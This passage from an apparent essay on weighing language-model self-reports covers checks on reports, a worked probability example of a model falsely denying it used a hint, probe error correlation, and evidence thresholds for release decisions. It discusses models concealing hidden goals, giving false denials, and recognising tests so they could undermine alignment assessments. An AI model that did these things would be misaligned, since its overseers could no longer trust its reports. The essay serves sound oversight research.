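Barez and colleagues recommend four checks on a model's self-reports. They are sensible, but a misleading report can pass any one of them.

| Check | A misleading report that could pass |
|---|---|
| Changing the cause that the model names should change its answer | A wellbeing rating that responds to steering but mostly follows interest |
| Probes, features and circuits should support the report | A claim of carrying the one that an activation reader repeats because it learned the same textbook account |
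| The report should stay the same when investigators reword or repeat the question | Any stock answer, such as carrying the one |
| The model's confidence should match how often its reports are right | A report on hidden states from a model whose confidence is accurate only on claims that researchers can check |

The checklist doesn't set a threshold for passing. Barez and colleagues ask for independent evidence, but they don't say how much less weight to give agreement from a reader built from the model itself. Investigators have to measure for themselves the errors that the reader shares with the model.

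Barez and colleagues also say that self-report alone cannot establish that something is absent, such as a hidden goal. A model without a hidden goal, a model that conceals one, and a model that has one but cannot report it may all give the same denial. The checklist is also hard to apply to a denial, because investigators can test a model's claim that price drove its choice by changing the price, but a claim to have no hidden goal doesn't identify anything they could change.

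Some denials are narrower. "I did not use the hint" concerns one known hint in one conversation, so investigators can test it.

### One denial from start to finish

Suppose a model chooses option D after a hint that favours D, then denies using the hint. The figures in this example are assumed. In 1,000 earlier cases where this model denied using a hint, it had used the hint in 300, so investigators start with a 30 per cent chance that the denial is false.

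This starting figure already takes the denial into account. If investigators had only a figure for all cases with a hint, they would need to adjust it for the denial, but probably not by much. If a model denies using a hint 95 per cent of the time when it has used it, and 99 per cent of the time when it hasn't, a denial lowers a 30 per cent chance that it used the hint to about 29 per cent.

The investigators apply a probe that flags 85 per cent of the cases in which the model used a hint and 10 per cent of those in which it did not. Of the 1,000 cases, it would flag 255 of the 300 in which the model used the hint and 70 of the 700 in which it did not. A flag therefore raises the chance that the model used the hint from 30 per cent to 78 per cent (255 out of 325).

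A second, separately trained probe with the same error rates also flags the case. If its errors are independent of the first probe's, both would flag about 217 of the 300 and 7 of the 700, so 97 per cent of the cases flagged by both would come from the 300. If the probes share every error, the second adds no evidence and the figure stays at 78 per cent. Investigators need to measure whether the errors are independent before they report 97 per cent.

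They can also rerun the question without the hint. Assume that the answer changes in 80 per cent of cases where the model used the hint, and by chance in 5 per cent of the others. Assume too that the rerun's errors are independent of the probe's.

| Evidence | Chance that the model used the hint |
|---|---|
| The denial alone | 30% |
| One probe flags the case | 78% |
| Two probes flag it, with independent errors | 97% |
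| Two probes flag it, with errors correlated at 0.5 | 86% |
| Two probes flag it, with every error shared | 78% |
| One probe flags it and the answer changes in the rerun | 98% |
| One probe flags it and the answer stays the same in the rerun | 43% |
| One probe does not flag it | 7% |

If removing the hint changes the answer, that adds more evidence than a second probe would, even a fully independent one. The model may have used the hint even if the answer stays the same, because it might have chosen D without it.

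That possibility could also cause the rerun and the probe to share errors. If researchers used reruns to label the probe's training examples, as Denamganaï did, they would have labelled such cases "not used", and the probe would have learned to miss them too. If neither check finds anything and their errors are independent, the chance that the model used the hint falls to 1.5 per cent. If the rerun misses every case that the probe misses, the chance falls only to 7 per cent, the same as with the probe alone.

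With many reruns, investigators can also estimate how often the hint changed the answer. If the model chooses D in 90 per cent of runs with the hint and 10 per cent without it, then at most 10 of every 90 hinted runs that end in D would have done so anyway. The hint therefore changed the answer in at least 80 of the 90, or about 89 per cent.

These results depend on the assumed figures. If the investigators had started at 5 per cent instead of 30, one flag would give 31 per cent, and a flag together with a changed answer would give 88. If their false-alarm rate of 10 per cent came from 4 false alarms in 40 known cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 24 per cent, which would put the 78 per cent result between about 60 and 93.

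Even at 98 per cent, the evidence shows only that the denial was probably false. The model may have been unable to detect the hint's influence on its answer, so the investigators could not say that it had lied.

### Grading the source and the information separately

Police and intelligence officers rarely have error rates for their sources, so many use grades. British naval intelligence introduced one grading scale during the Second World War, and NATO countries later adopted it. An officer gives the source a letter from A (reliable) to E (unreliable), and the information a number from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable). F and 6 mean that the officer cannot judge. If a reliable agent's report contradicts everything else, the officer might grade it A5.

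Grading the source and the information separately should stop a source's good record from hiding a weak report, but officers often treat the two grades as one. An American army study from 1968 found that most reports received matching grades, such as B with 2. In two experiments published in 2023, David Mandel and colleagues asked professional analysts (25 in one, 27 in the other) to estimate from the grades alone how likely information was to be accurate. The more the two grades conflicted, the less the analysts agreed with one another and the less consistent each was when shown the same grades again. The scale therefore worked worst when the grades conflicted, which is when separate grades should be most useful.

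The top grade for information also rewards confirmation regardless of where it came from, so several reports based on the same forged Niger papers could have received a 1. British police use a different scale, which records whether the source knew the information directly or heard it from someone else and, for second-hand information, whether anything corroborates it. American courts ask a similar question about basis of knowledge.

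Investigators of language models should keep the source and the claim separate in the same way, because a probe might have an excellent record on hints and no record on hidden goals. But where they have measured error rates, they should report those instead of letter grades. Readers interpret "usually reliable" differently, so it is clearer to report, for example, "a hit rate of 85 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent in 400 known cases".

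### How much support each decision needs

Courts require more support for a conviction than for a search, and investigators can also ask for more as the consequences become more serious. The following levels are a proposal, not an established standard.

| Decision | Suggested minimum support |
|---|---|
| Open an inquiry | One source with a plausible basis, such as an admission by the model or a theme that recurs in descriptions of several tokens |
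| Publish a finding | An intervention with the predicted result, a second source with error rates measured on claims of the same kind, and a probability of at least 95% after allowing for shared errors |
| Rely on a reassuring report when releasing a model | Searches that found most planted examples of the same problem, at least one check that training never used, tests by people outside the company, and a conclusion that would still hold without the self-report |

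The first level is low because a false lead wastes only time. Barez and colleagues likewise consider self-reports suitable for suggesting hypotheses and deciding what to examine first. In the worked case, one flag from the probe would justify an inquiry, and a flag together with a changed answer would justify publication if the error rates were well measured.

Release decisions are different because the two possible mistakes are so unequal. Suppose that an unnecessary delay costs D, that releasing a model with a dangerous hidden goal costs L, and that p is the chance that the model has one. Delay is the better choice when pL is greater than (1 − p)D, which means when

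p > D/(D + L).

If L is 50 times D, developers should delay whenever the chance is above about 2 per cent. A worrying report can therefore justify a delay even when it is far too weak to publish, while a reassuring one needs very good support to justify going ahead.

Developers would struggle to get that support from present methods. Suppose they start with a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden goal, and their search gives a false alarm for 10 per cent of models without one. The search would have to detect about 84 per cent of hidden goals for a finding of nothing to lower the chance to 2 per cent. The agents with autoencoders won their game at most 15 per cent of the time. A search with that detection rate and no false alarms would lower the chance only from 10 per cent to about 9 per cent if it found nothing.

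Developers combine many kinds of evidence. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, specialist teams test a model for dangerous capabilities and write a report, which a separate team critiques. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer and its chief executive then decide which safety standard the model needs. Anthropic also consults outside experts. The separate review team is a useful safeguard, but its members work for the company that wants to release the model.

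The testing tools can also share an origin. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that Claude models did much of the evaluation of Opus 4.8. One summarised its training transcripts, and others questioned it and scored the results. The essay argues that their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The UK's AI Security Institute also tested the model, but on fewer scenarios. A developer could find out how much the shared origin matters by having people and other companies' models grade the same transcripts.

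### What the written record should disclose

Readers of the final report must be able to judge the sources without repeating the investigation, so the record should begin with the exact claim, the question that produced it, and every answer the model gave, including those that did not fit the claim. It should also state what the model's training rewarded it for saying about itself.

For each source, the record should list what researchers built it from, which layer and tokens it used, whether it had access to the model's explanation, and how it did on known cases. It should give case counts as well as percentages, and the measured overlap between sources. If nobody measured the overlap, the record should note this and give two results, one assuming the sources' errors are fully shared and one assuming they are independent. In the worked case, these are 78 and 97 per cent.

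Investigators should also list the checks that failed or found nothing. If they tried 20 tools and reported only the two that agreed, the agreement could easily be due to chance. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues disclose that the result of their experiment on rewards for even numbers apparently does not replicate on the public version of Opus 4.6.

A conclusion about safety usually depends on several claims, and a reader should be able to see which evidence supports each one. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 separates what the company expected from experience with earlier models, the results of its alignment assessment, and whether the model could have undermined that assessment. If someone later shows that the model could recognise the tests, readers will know which part of the argument to reconsider.

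The record should also include the model's history. *Whose Psychiatry Was Summoned?* lists what a psychiatrist normally uses to check a patient's account, including developmental history, relatives' accounts and long-term observation. It says that the psychiatrist who interviewed Claude Mythos Preview for about 20 hours had none of these. Developers can supply rough equivalents, such as training data, earlier versions of the model and records of ordinary use. These would have been useful, because other testers found that the model's stated preferences among harmless tasks only weakly predicted which ones it chose.

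Finally, the record should name the exact version of the model, because further training can change both the model's states and its reports about them. It should also name the version of each tool and list every later decision that relied on the finding, so that if a probe turns out to be faulty, the developers can find and reconsider every conclusion that used it. The American agencies could not easily do this when Curveball's story proved false.
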